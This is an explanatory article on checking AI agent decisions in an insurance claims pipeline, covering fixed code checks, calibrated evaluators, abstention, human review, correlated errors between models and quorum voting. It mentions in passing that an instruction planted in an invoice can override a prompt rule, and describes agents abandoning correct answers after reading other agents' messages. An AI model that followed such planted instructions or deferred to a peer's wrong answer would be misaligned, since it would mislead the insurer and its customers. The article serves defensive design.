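# Checking AI decisions without relying on agreement between agents: fixed checks, calibrated evaluators, expert review and abstention

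## What does it mean to check a decision without relying on agents' agreement?

An AI decision pipeline is a series of software steps that gathers evidence, proposes a decision and acts on it, for instance by sending money or changing a prescription. In many recent pipelines, agents do most of the work. An agent is a language model that reads inputs, calls tools such as a database search or a payment service, and proposes or takes actions over several steps. Any one agent can be wrong, so designers often add more agents, have them vote, debate or review one another's work, and treat their agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Agreement means only that two or more agents gave the same answer. Controls that don't rely on agreement base their verdict on a rule that runs as code, a check of the live database, an evaluator with a measured error rate or a qualified person's review of the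 file, or they decline to decide.

Insurers already run pipelines of this kind. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under AUD 500 for food that spoiled in a power cut. A planner agent starts the work and a cyber agent oversees data security. Other agents confirm that the policy covers the loss, that a storm occurred where and when the claim says, and that nothing suggests fraud. A payout agent then sets the amount, and an audit agent summarizes the other agents' decisions for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. Allianz processes some other claims without a person. *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of claims in its German pet insurance business were fully automated in 2025.

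The running example is a fictional home insurer. Its intake agent reads the claim form, policy, photographs and invoices, and enters the key facts into fields. A coverage agent decides whether the policy covers the loss, a payout agent calculates the payment, and a review agent approves or objects. If the review agent approves, a payment tool sends the money, and no person takes part unless a control stops the claim. One policyholder reports that a pipe burst on 3 March and ruined the kitchen floor. The repair invoice is for 4,200 dollars and the policy has a 500-dollar deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays), so the agents propose to pay 3,700 dollars.

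That one figure depends on many separate judgments. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a collection of test cases for insurance claims, groups them into eligibility, event and causation, and coverage and exclusions, followed by the amount, and breaks each group into rules that are true or false of the case. For the kitchen floor, the questions include whether the policy was in force on 3 March, whether the pipe burst or had dripped for months, whether the policy excludes slow leaks, and whether 4,200 dollars is the right cost. A control that settles one of these questions may not help settle another.

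### Controls and their errors

A control is any step that can stop a proposed decision before it takes effect. A fixed check is a control written as ordinary code that calls no model and returns the same verdict for the same inputs. An evaluator is a model or program that judges whether an output is acceptable when no fixed check can decide, for example whether a plumber's report supports the word "burst". *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a design that adds a verification layer to agent systems, makes much the same distinction between "gates" and "judges", and runs the gate first because it needs no model call.

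A control can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a bad decision that the control lets through, such as a payout on a policy that had lapsed. A false alarm is a good decision that it blocks or sends to review. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which concerns checks on an agent's action before it runs, treats false passes as worse because they go unnoticed, whereas the agent can retry after a needless refusal. The difference is smaller for an insurer. Money sent in error is hard to get back, but every week's delay also harms a household with a ruined floor.

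Instead of passing or blocking a decision, the system can abstain, which means not deciding the case automatically. It can then escalate the case to a domain reviewer, a person with the subject knowledge and authority to decide it. For the burst pipe, that person is a claims adjuster. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) gives two typical grounds for manual review: low confidence and unresolved conflicts between sources.

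A check doesn't help if the agents can ignore its verdict. Afoud and Wu therefore require a controller, ordinary program logic outside the model, to enforce the verdict. *Governing the Edge* (Singh and Bhowmick, 2026) shows one way to do this in a system for underwriting, which means deciding whether to insure an applicant and at what price. A case reaches the pricing agent only if it passes the compliance step. If it fails, the system sends it straight to a human underwriter without calling a model.

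### The sorting test

One question sorts controls by how far they depend on the agents: would the verdict change if every agent said the same wrong thing?

Suppose the customer missed a premium and the policy lapsed on 28 February. The copy in the claim file dates from January and shows cover until December. All four agents read that copy and conclude that the policy was in force. Their agreement confirms this about as well as buying several copies of the same newspaper confirms a headline. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* cites the newspaper example from section 265 of Wittgenstein's book.

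The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the point an exact form. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who hears one expert endorse a claim and then learns that a second expert concurs. Translated to the insurer, let H be the statement that the proposed payout is right, A the event that a first agent approves it, and B the event that a second agent does. By Bayes' rule the two approvals together multiply the odds on H by

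$$\frac{P(A \mid H)}{P(A \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, H)}{P(B \mid A, \text{not } H)}$$

The second fraction is the second agent's entire contribution. If B follows A blindly, the fraction's numerator and denominator are both 1, and the second approval adds nothing. The same holds if B follows A only 80% of the time but does so equally often whether A is right or wrong, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a second opinion a "non-discriminating reflector".

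In an invented example, the insurer has 1,000 proposed payouts, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The first agent approves 855 of the right ones and 45 of the wrong ones, so 95% of what it approves is right. A second agent that reflects the first 80% of the time, whether or not the payout is right, approves 684 and 36 of these, and the share is still 95%. It stops 9 wrong payouts but also holds up 171 good claims, and the insurer could have done as well by refusing every fifth claim at random. A different reviewer that also approves 684 of the right payouts but only 18 of the wrong ones raises the share to 97.4%. Both reviewers agree with the first agent most of the time, but they differ in how they respond when it is wrong, which is the difference the sorting test is meant to detect. The verdict therefore has to change *because* the answer is wrong, since a control that blocks at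 random would change its verdict too.

A schema check compares an output with a schema, a formal description of the fields, types and allowed values the output must have. The proposal for the kitchen floor contains a number for the amount, a valid date and the permitted value "in force", so it passes whether or not the policy has lapsed. If all four agents had left out the date of loss, the check would have blocked the claim despite their agreement. The result of the test therefore depends on both the control and the kind of error, and a fixed check can be wholly independent of the agents for one kind of error and useless for another.

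A live query of the insurer's policy database does better on the lapse. It returns the policy's status on 3 March as "lapsed", however many agents believed otherwise. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) counts database fields and transaction receipts among the evidence that can be independent of a model's narrative. But if the intake agent copied the policy number wrongly and the query uses that number, the database returns the correct status of a different policy.

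A second agent that reviews the decision by reading the same file finds the same January copy and approves. It may do better if it can look outside the file. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes ACCORD, a method by Jiang and colleagues in which a second agent receives the task, the first agent's history and the code that the first agent is about to run. The second agent can make read-only calls to the live environment, in up to five rounds, before it approves or rejects the code. If it rejects the code, the system discards it and the first agent drafts again with the reviewer's observations. Both agents run on the same model, but a reviewer with this access could look up the lapsed policy. Whether it passes the sorting test depends on whether it makes that lookup. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) uses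 a sensible criterion, counting a query to the running service as verification but not an unsupported statement that the result "looks correct".

The language-model evaluator is a harder case. Suppose adjusters have labelled several hundred past claims as acceptable or not, and the insurer has tested the evaluator on held-out claims, which it did not use to build or tune the evaluator. It has also calibrated the evaluator by matching its scores to what the labels show. Even after this testing and calibration, an evaluator that reads the January copy will probably approve the claim on the lapsed policy too. But the insurer can use the labelled claims to measure how often the evaluator objects when the agents agree on a wrong answer, provided that the set includes such cases.

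The last case is a person who sees only the agents' summary, which reads "cover confirmed, cause: burst pipe, invoice matches". She thinks differently from the agents, and she may have a licence and has twenty years of experience with claims. She will notice a contradiction or an absurd amount, but she can't notice the lapse in cover because all her facts come from the agents. Project Nemo's final step has this weakness when the claims professional relies on the audit agent's summary alone, and much less of it when he or she opens the file. Allianz also trains its staff to challenge AI recommendations, but they need evidence on which to base a challenge.

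### Where independence comes from

As the five cases suggest, independence is a matter of degree. Goldman asks only for partial independence, and he describes two ways a second opinion can have it. The second party can form its opinion without relying on the first, as when two eyewitnesses each saw the event. Or it can start from the first party's reasons and test them against objections the first party never considered. A review agent told to look for signs of a slow leak is meant to work in the second way. The database query works in the first way, and its strength comes from using information that never passed through the agents.

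A check can also use a different mechanism from the agent it checks. Code that subtracts 500 from 4,200 uses the same two numbers as the payout agent but cannot make a language model's arithmetic mistakes. A reviewing model from a second developer offers less of this difference, because models can have correlated errors, meaning that they fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Afoud and Wu count a verdict as external if it comes from a component distinct from the one that produced the work. Even a separate call to the same model with restricted input can qualify, though they prefer a separate model. By the sorting test, such a call may still be only a reflector. They also write that determinism makes the results of code repeatable but does not make them correct.

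An evaluator also depends on the source of its labels. If the insurer labels its past claims with the agents' own majority answers, every shared mistake enters the test set as a correct answer, and an evaluator that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. The labels have to come from adjusters who have not seen the agents' answers or from what later happened to the claim. For example, the experts who reviewed a sample of *InsClaimBench* cases did not have access to the reference answers, and Allianz has dashboards that compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes.

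Designers most easily overlook who controls the fields that a check reads. Singh and Bhowmick's system has a rule, in plain code, that stops any commercial vehicle application whose worst driver has two or more major violations in three years. In their worked case, a courier's driver has three, so the rule stops the application. But a language model extracted that number from the application document. If the model had written zero, the code would have passed the driver every time. Singh and Bhowmick acknowledge this and plan to connect the rules to verified results from outside sources, such as the official driving record.

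The payment system in *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) does not rely on agents' agreement to check card details. The customer enters the card number, code tests its checksum, and the program stores it in a variable. Later steps read the number directly from that variable, so no agent has to repeat it and risk garbling it. The home insurer can handle the policy number and the customer's bank account the same way.

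*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks constraints by who can break them, and the same ranking can be used to compare ways of checking a decision. A prompt instruction never to pay more than $5,000 fails if the model makes a mistake or follows a contrary instruction planted in an invoice. Code that checks the amount fails only if it has a bug. An agent without access to the payment tool cannot make the payment.

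### One claim through the controls

Suppose instead that the premium arrived on time and the policy was in force on 3 March. The insurer applies its controls to the 3,700-dollar proposal in this order.

1. The schema check confirms that the proposal has every required field in the right form, so that later steps do not work from a missing date or an amount in words.
2. The policy check compares the payout with the insurer's written rules on who may do what and under which conditions, among them the sum that the pipeline may pay without a person's approval.
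3. The freshness check tests whether each piece of evidence and each earlier approval is still valid, and fetches a new copy of the January policy document.
4. The evaluator judges what no rule can settle, namely whether the plumber's report and the photographs support a burst pipe, and returns a score close to the middle of its range.
5. Abstention keeps that doubtful score from turning into a payment or a refusal, and the case goes to an adjuster.
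6. The adjuster, as domain reviewer, opens the photographs and the report themselves, finds a clean split in the pipe and no old staining, and approves the 3,700 dollars.
7. The precondition check, a read-only query of the live systems just before the transfer, confirms that the policy record still shows cover for 3 March and that nobody has already paid this claim, and the program releases the money.

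## Why can several agents agree and still be wrong?

The four agents that approved a claim on a lapsed policy agreed because they had all read the same outdated copy of the policy. Shared evidence is a common cause of wrong agreement. Models with similar training can also have the same blind spots, some cases are hard for every model, and an agent that reads another agent's answer may adopt it. All of these produce correlated errors, which make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than it would be if the agents' errors were independent.

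### The arithmetic of a unanimous vote

Suppose the home insurer has three agents judge every claim. Each agent is wrong on 10% of claims, and the only answers are "pay" and "refuse", so two wrong agents always give the same wrong answer. If the agents err independently, all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001 and all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Out of 10,000 claims, they agree on 7,300, and 10 of those answers (0.14%) are wrong.

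Now let a common cause decide half of the claims, perhaps a smudged invoice or a misleading sentence in the policy. On these claims the three agents are all right nine times in ten and all wrong one time in ten. On the other half they err independently, as before. Each agent still errs on 10% of claims, so a test of any single agent would show no change. But the chances of a unanimous answer become

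$$P(\text{all wrong}) = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.001 = 0.0505$$

$$P(\text{all right}) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.729 = 0.8145$$

The agents now agree on 8,650 of the 10,000 claims, and 505 of those answers are wrong. That error rate of 5.8% is about 43 times the rate for independent agents. An insurer that tracked only the agreement rate would see it rise from 73% to 86.5% and might well take that for an improvement.

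The usual measure of this dependence is the correlation between two agents' errors. For agents with the same error rate *p* it is

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

which is 0 when the agents err independently and 1 when they always fail together. In the example both agents of a pair are wrong on 5.5% of claims, so ρ = (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.5. The effect also shows in Goldman's formula for the value of a second opinion. With independent errors, a second approval multiplies the odds that a payout is right by 0.9/0.1, or 9. With the common cause, the second agent repeats a right verdict 95% of the time and a wrong one 55% of the time, so its approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.7.

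### Similar training and hard cases

An obvious remedy is to use models from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference this makes. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

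On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both missed a question would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance, but pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

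Sharing a developer raises the rate at which two models agree when both are wrong by only 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture adds 7.6 points on the Hugging Face data. Most of the agreement therefore remains when an insurer buys its second model from a different company. More accurate models also agree more often when both are wrong, even after allowing for developer and architecture. Part of this may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would lead strong models to the same "wrong" answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and it would take a new measurement to show how far the pattern holds for current ones, but the trend gives no reason to expect that better models will disagree more often when both are wrong.

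Kim and colleagues also had models act as judges, marking another model's answer as correct when it matched their own. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it gave credit for the mistakes they shared. The insurer's review agent would likewise approve a payout agent's mistakes if both misread policies in the same way. In a separate simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' preferences were random and unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Similarly, appealing a refusal to a second model may do little to help a policyholder.

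These leaderboard figures describe what happens when two models are both wrong, but not how often they are both wrong on the same case. For pay-or-refuse decisions, only that frequency matters, because two agents that are both wrong must give the same answer. Hard cases alone can raise it, since one agent's mistake suggests that the claim is hard and that the others may be wrong too. Suppose 80% of claims are easy, with each agent wrong on 2% of them, and 20% are hard, with each agent wrong on 42%. The overall error rate is again 10%. Even if the agents err independently within each group, the correlation over all claims is 0.28 and a unanimous answer is wrong 1.8% of the time, 13 times the rate for fully independent errors.

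Real decisions show more correlation than that. A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if some event happens, so someone has to decide afterwards whether it did. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models from different developers on this task, using 1,189 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model that is called GPT-5 nano in some parts of the thesis and GPT-4o in others. Each model was right about 82% of the time, and the correlations between their errors ran from 0.53 to 0.69. When all three gave the same answer without seeing one another's, that answer was wrong 11.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, at the same error rates, about 1% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

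Some subjects were much harder than others. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. Difficulty can't explain all the errors, though, because Kota gave the three models identical search results.

### The same evidence

One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but the search returned ten articles that listed that season's hosts without mentioning him, and all three models answered no. Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass a certain level during 2025. It did, but the search returned only forecasts from earlier years, and all three models took the lack of any report as proof that it hadn't. A fourth model reading the same articles would probably have made the same mistake. In the insurer's case, a file that omits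 the missed premium looks just as complete as one for a customer who paid on time.

Discussion might still help if one agent notices a detail that the others overlooked. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) examined a panel of three agents that had to decide whether a text supports a claim. All three ran on GPT-5.5 Chat and read the same text, but one was told to act as a skeptic, one as an advocate and one as a domain expert. They first answered alone, then read one another's arguments and could revise their answers. A fixed rule combined their final votes.

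Across six test sets totaling 1,950 cases, the panel scored between 8.5 points better and 4.4 points worse than a single model. It was reliably better on two sets and reliably worse on one, with no reliable difference on the other three. But the single model was GPT-5 mini, so the comparison mixes the effect of debate with the effect of changing models. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge, the panel's 8.5-point gain became a 1.3-point loss.

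The results within the panel are more informative because the model stays the same. The second round of arguments mostly repeated the first, with a median difference in meaning of 0.068, where 0 is a repetition. Compared with the single model, the panel often seemed to have moved its threshold for rejecting claims. On one set it caught 10.7 points more of the unsupported claims but also rejected 6.7 points more of the supported ones. Rewriting the agents' instructions didn't help much either, as 49 of 120 held-out cases stayed wrong under every version tried. For the insurer, a debate might make the agents stricter or more lenient about slow leaks, but none of them would learn from it that the policy lapsed on 28 February.

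### Agents that read each other

An agent that would have answered correctly from good evidence can also abandon its answer after reading another agent's. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect in a simple handoff, where one agent drafts an answer and a second receives the draft along with enough evidence to answer for itself. The experiment kept the second agent's task and evidence fixed and varied only the draft, which was hidden, shown as written, or edited to reach the opposite conclusion. It covered all 25 combinations of five receiving models and five sets of questions.

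The receivers could answer 2,667 of the questions without help. After reading the first agent's message, they got 297 of these wrong, or 11.1%, and 32% in the worst of the 25 combinations. Both percentages include questions where the message was right, so the risk from a wrong message is higher. On one set of database questions, for example, the first agent was wrong 92 times. The receiver could answer 17 of those questions alone, but got 11 of the 17 wrong after reading the message.

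Gong and colleagues inspected 82 cases in which an agent gave up a right answer after reading another agent's message. In 77 of them, the receiver switched to the sender's particular wrong answer. One receiver lost 17 right answers when it reconsidered the database questions with the message but only 2 when it reconsidered them without it, so a second look at the question doesn't explain the switches. In all 11 combinations tested, changing a message's conclusion from right to wrong lowered the receiver's accuracy, and changing it from wrong to right raised it.

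Several natural defences failed. Neither labelling the message as unverified tool output nor adding an instruction to put the evidence first made a detectable difference on the question set large enough to test this. Step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. In many of the written-out reasoning steps, the receiver cited the right evidence but still adopted the wrong answer. Letting the receiver answer before reading the message didn't help either, because it then revised its own good answer. An insurer that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the program store the review agent's first verdict before showing it the payout agent's reasoning, and use that stored verdict in the decision.

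These experiments were limited to a single message, with ideal evidence for every receiver and a definite answer to every question, so longer exchanges may go differently. Kota also had the three models debate, and their accuracy was 76%, about five points below the worst single model. Kota attributes the drop to confident wrong models persuading right ones, but the counts in the thesis don't support this, because the debate turned 45 right answers wrong and 43 wrong answers right, a net loss of two. On questions where the models already agreed before the debate, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous answers in the voting system. Most of the drop must have come from something other than persuasion.

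Communication between agents also changes how reliable a given level of agreement is. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the share of agents behind an answer with how often that answer was right. When agents answered mathematics problems separately, the vote share understated accuracy, because the agents that were wrong gave different wrong answers. When agents passed their answers down a chain on questions designed around common misconceptions, the vote share overstated accuracy. Four votes out of five can therefore indicate different levels of accuracy in two pipelines that use the same models.

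### What agreement is good for

Voting can still reduce errors. In the insurer's example, a majority of three independent agents is wrong on 2.8% of claims, compared with 10% for one agent. If the common cause affects half the claims, the majority is wrong on 6.4%. The gain in practice can be much smaller. Three independent models as accurate as Kota's would reach about 91% accuracy by majority vote. Kota's models actually reached 82.9%, half a percentage point above the best single model, and weighting the votes by confidence added another half point.

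Messages can also help the agents that receive them. Gong and colleagues found that, across all the questions in their experiments, the help and harm nearly cancelled for receivers with their own evidence, with a net effect of −0.6 points. But when the sender was right, removing the message lowered the receiver's score by more than 20 points. A pipeline that blocked every message would lose this help, and one that tried to block only the wrong messages would need a good detector. On one question set, at least 94% of the blocked messages would have to be wrong for blocking to improve results overall.

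Disagreement may be the most useful result of a vote, and finding it takes no further work from the agents once they have answered. In Kota's data, the majority answer was wrong in 42% of two-to-one splits, against 11.7% of unanimous votes, so a split is a good reason to send a case to a person. But many mistakes occur without a split. Of the majority vote's 203 mistakes, 114 were unanimous, so a reviewer who received all 211 split cases would have seen only the other 89. Splits are even less useful as a warning when agents' errors are correlated, because agents that make the same mistake don't disagree.

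### Quorum designs

Some designers use voting as the only control, so the system acts only after it receives a required set of approvals, called a quorum. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claims for a quorum in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Their system breaks a job into small steps and has five agents do each step. It groups answers with similar meanings and picks from the largest group. If that group holds less than 60% of the answers, the system adds agents, up to 13. They claim that with agents that each err 5% of the time, the system reaches 3.4 defects per million, the manufacturing standard it is named after.

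That figure is a calculation. An appendix explains that the defect rates follow directly from the binomial formula, which assumes independent errors. Patel and colleagues do consider correlation, and they give this limit on the system's error:

$$P_{\text{system}} \le (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{independent}} + \rho\,p$$

The paper describes the same situation as the smudged invoices. In a share ρ of cases, all the agents are right or wrong together, so the vote is no more accurate than one agent. In the rest, they err independently. The paper concludes that with 11 agents and a 5% error rate, the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the standard.

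Its own formula contradicts this. Eleven independent agents with a 5% error rate produce a wrong majority about 5.8 times in a million. With ρ = 0.99, the limit is

$$0.01 \times 0.0000058 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0495$$

or 49,500 defects per million, practically the same as using one agent. The slip is in the expression for the highest tolerable correlation, whose numerator is *p* minus the target. Solving the formula gives the target minus the independent error rate. With 11 agents that is negative, because 5.8 per million already misses the target at zero correlation, and the paper says elsewhere that 13 agents are needed. With 13, the highest tolerable correlation is roughly 0.00005. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between different model families, which puts the formula's limit at about 4,000 defects per million. That is far better than 50,000, but more than a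 thousand times the target.

The formula is also not a general bound, although the paper presents it as one. It holds for one pattern of dependence, and other patterns can produce the same correlation. For three agents with a 10% error rate and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a majority error of 6.4%. But suppose no agent is ever wrong alone. Each of the three possible pairs is wrong together on 4.5% of claims while the third agent is right, and all three are wrong on 1%. The error rates and pairwise correlations are unchanged, but the majority is now wrong on 14.5% of claims, which is worse than a single agent. A unanimous answer is wrong only 1.2% of the time, compared with 5.8% under the formula's pattern. An insurer that wants to know how often its agents fail together has to count their joint failures on labelled claims, because error rates and pairwise correlations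 aren't enough to work it out.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) assumes that agents' errors are correlated. Its system checks proposed changes to cloud infrastructure, such as deleting backups or opening a firewall. For each change, it picks two, four or seven reviewing agents, depending on the risk, and limits how many may share a model family or a role. Votes from agents with better records count more, and certain specialists can veto a change. Separate software carries out the change only after checking the signed votes.

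The test used 500 scenarios generated from templates. On the held-out ones, a single agent reviewing its own proposal approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes. A quorum of copies of one model approved 21.0%, so the extra votes did not reduce the rate. The full system approved 0.3%. Its rate rose to 3.7% without vetoes, to 6.9% without the diversity rules, and to 8.4% in a simulation in which the reviewers' errors were fully correlated.

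The gap between 21.0% and 0.3% probably overstates the value of diversity, because the comparison changes the reviewers' strength as well as their variety. The copies all ran on a compact, fast model, while the mixed quorum could also use two frontier models. Unlike agents that share a claim file, each reviewer also gets a current extract of the system's state from trusted software, and the proposing agent has no part in choosing it. A reviewer can therefore find that the backup marked for deletion is the only one left, however persuasive the proposal is.

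He and Yu labelled their scenarios by running code over the system state, the proposed change and the evidence, then checked the labels by hand. The rule-based baseline in their test approved 34.7% of the unsafe changes, but it received only the structured request and its metadata. For these scenarios at least, code with access to the same state as the reviewers might have caught, without a vote, many of the unsafe changes the baseline approved.

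## Which requirements can a fixed check settle?

A fixed check can settle a requirement only if nothing in it needs interpretation, and many requirements combine calculation with judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare two timestamps to check whether the disclosure was on time, but deciding whether the conflict is material takes judgment.

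The kitchen-floor claim divides in the same way. Suppose the policy covers a "sudden" escape of water, requires the customer to report it within 60 days, and pays the "reasonable cost" of repairs. Code can count the days from 3 March to the report, but it can't decide whether the pipe failed suddenly or whether 4,200 dollars is reasonable. The insurer therefore has to split its requirements into separate conditions and decide whether to check each one with code or give it to a judge, meaning a model or a person who interprets the evidence.

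### Rules and standards

Lawyers draw a similar line between rules and standards. A rule attaches a definite result to stated facts. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a 65-mile-per-hour speed limit. Anyone who drives faster has broken the law, whatever the circumstances. A duty to drive safely is a standard, because someone has to weigh the weather, the traffic and the road before deciding whether the driver complied.

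Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever applies a standard decides what it requires afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write but less to interpret and apply. A fixed check must contain its whole test before it receives a claim, so it can enforce a rule but not a standard.

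An insurer can turn a standard into a rule by replacing "reasonable cost" with, for example, "no more than 20% above the regional price list". The rule takes research to write but almost no effort to apply. However, it tests something slightly different from reasonableness, so the insurer would refuse a fair invoice for an unusual hardwood and approve an inflated one that stays under the limit. Lawyers call these faults overinclusiveness and underinclusiveness, and the insurer accepts some of both whenever it replaces a standard with a rule.

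The difficulty of assessing a condition doesn't determine whether a fixed check can settle it. Rhodes points out that a checkable condition can be tedious to check, and that one requiring judgment can be obvious to anyone who reads the file.

### Two sorting errors

If the insurer uses code for a requirement that needs judgment, the code checks something easier instead. In Rhodes's example, the code clears every disclosure that mentions a conflict at all. The insurer's version might search the plumber's report for the word "burst" and pass a report that reads "no sign of a burst". Nobody notices these false passes, because the log shows "passed" just as it would for a sound check. Rhodes calls this error over-claiming.

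Under-claiming is the opposite error, as when the insurer pays for a model call to compare two dates. This waste is at least visible, since someone can count the calls. Under-claiming can also reduce accuracy. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of tasks for agents that operate desktop software, compared two ways of marking 120 finished tasks. Results from code that read the application's state matched the human annotators' on 113 tasks, while results from a model judge that used screenshots matched on 95.

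Rhodes's cost model puts both errors in one sum:

$$\text{cost} = N(1-q)\,c + N\,q\,f\,L$$

Here *N* is the number of times the pipeline evaluates a condition, *q* the share of evaluations that go to code, *c* the price of a judge call, *f* the share of evaluations sent to code that needed judgment, and *L* the expected loss from each of those. Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a year with 20 conditions each, and a judge call costs one cent. Sending every evaluation to a judge costs $2,000, and sending 60% to code instead saves $1,200. But if 5% of the evaluations sent to code needed judgment, and one in a hundred of those 6,000 results in a $1,000 overpayment, the insurer loses $60,000. A judge would have missed some of those overpayments too, but with figures like these, a condition should go to a judge when it is unclear whether code can settle it.

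Small error rates also compound across a claim's conditions. If each of the 20 conditions independently has a 95% chance of being sorted correctly, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 are.

### What happens when models do the sorting

If nobody has sorted a pipeline's rules, a model could be used to identify which ones are checkable. Rhodes tested this on 832 conditions from six sources. Two sources supplied 200 clear cases, which were either instructions that code can verify, such as a word limit, or open-ended questions that turn on the quality of the answer. Another 231 conditions, which Rhodes calls regulatory text, came from the EU AI Act and guidance by FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers. The rules of one working credit agent supplied 73, and the other 328 were synthetic conditions with known labels.

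Four models from three developers (GPT-4o, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B) had to label every condition as either checkable or a judgment. They produced about 22,000 labels across repeated runs with different instructions and wordings.

Rhodes measures the models' agreement with Cohen's kappa, because raw agreement misleads when raters favour one label. Two raters who each answer "no" 80% of the time without looking at the case will still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a page from the University of York, has an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects and do no better than chance. Kappa subtracts the chance agreement:

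$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases, but from 0.20 to 0.50 on the regulatory text. GPT-4o and Llama had the lowest kappa. GPT-4o classified 41 of the 231 conditions as checkable and Llama classified 145, with 39 in common. They therefore agreed on 123 conditions, or 53.2%, compared with 41.8% expected by chance, so kappa is (0.532 − 0.418)/(1 − 0.418) ≈ 0.20.

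That figure is low partly because kappa can be low when labels are very uneven, even if raters nearly always agree. In a review step by Weng and colleagues, kappa was 0.44 while another agreement measure was 0.94. For GPT-4o and Llama, kappa couldn't have exceeded 0.23 given how often each used the label "checkable". Llama accepted nearly everything GPT-4o accepted, so the two differed mainly in strictness. Even so, an insurer that switched from one model to the other would route 108 of the 231 conditions differently.

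Picking the strictest model would be enough if the same model were always strictest. The table gives each model's error rates, measured against Rhodes's reference labels.

| Model | Checkable conditions called judgments, regulatory text | Judgments called checkable, regulatory text | Judgments called checkable, credit agent's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 1% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 54% | 6% | 29% |
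| Llama-3.1-70B | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 12% | 22% | 62% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four models on the regulatory text but the most permissive on the credit agent's rules, where all four tended to call judgments checkable. Rhodes attributes this to rules for agents looking mechanical, because they name fields such as `customer_consent_logged`.

The labels also depended on wording. When fixed templates rephrased a condition without changing its meaning, GPT-4o reversed its label on 44% of the disputed conditions and 7% of the undisputed ones. Opus reversed its label on 33% and 5%, respectively. Llama, however, reversed its labels slightly more often on the undisputed conditions.

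More detailed instructions resolved some of the models' disagreements, but often with the wrong label. After Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples, the models became unanimous on 71 regulatory conditions they had previously disputed. Their new label was right for only 57.7% of these, whereas calling all 71 checkable would have been right for 74.6%. In 29 of the 30 errors, the models were too cautious and sent a checkable condition to a judge. When Rhodes used eight different examples, also correct, the models became unanimous on a partly different set of conditions, and 75.9% of those labels were right. On the credit agent's rules, the more detailed instructions didn't reduce disagreement.

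Longer reasoning didn't help either, at least in the one small model that Rhodes tried. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B classified 92% of the judgments in the credit agent's rules as checkable, more than any of the other four models.

### When all four models agree

A cautious pipeline could use code only for conditions that every model calls checkable. On the regulatory text, the models unanimously called 33 conditions checkable and were right about 32 of them, a precision of 97%, but these made up only 21% of the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, they agreed on 41 conditions, but 7 of those needed judgment, so precision fell to 83%. Since 67% of the credit agent's conditions are checkable anyway, the models' agreement added fairly little. As with the agents that all misread the same file, unanimity is weak evidence when the models share a bias.

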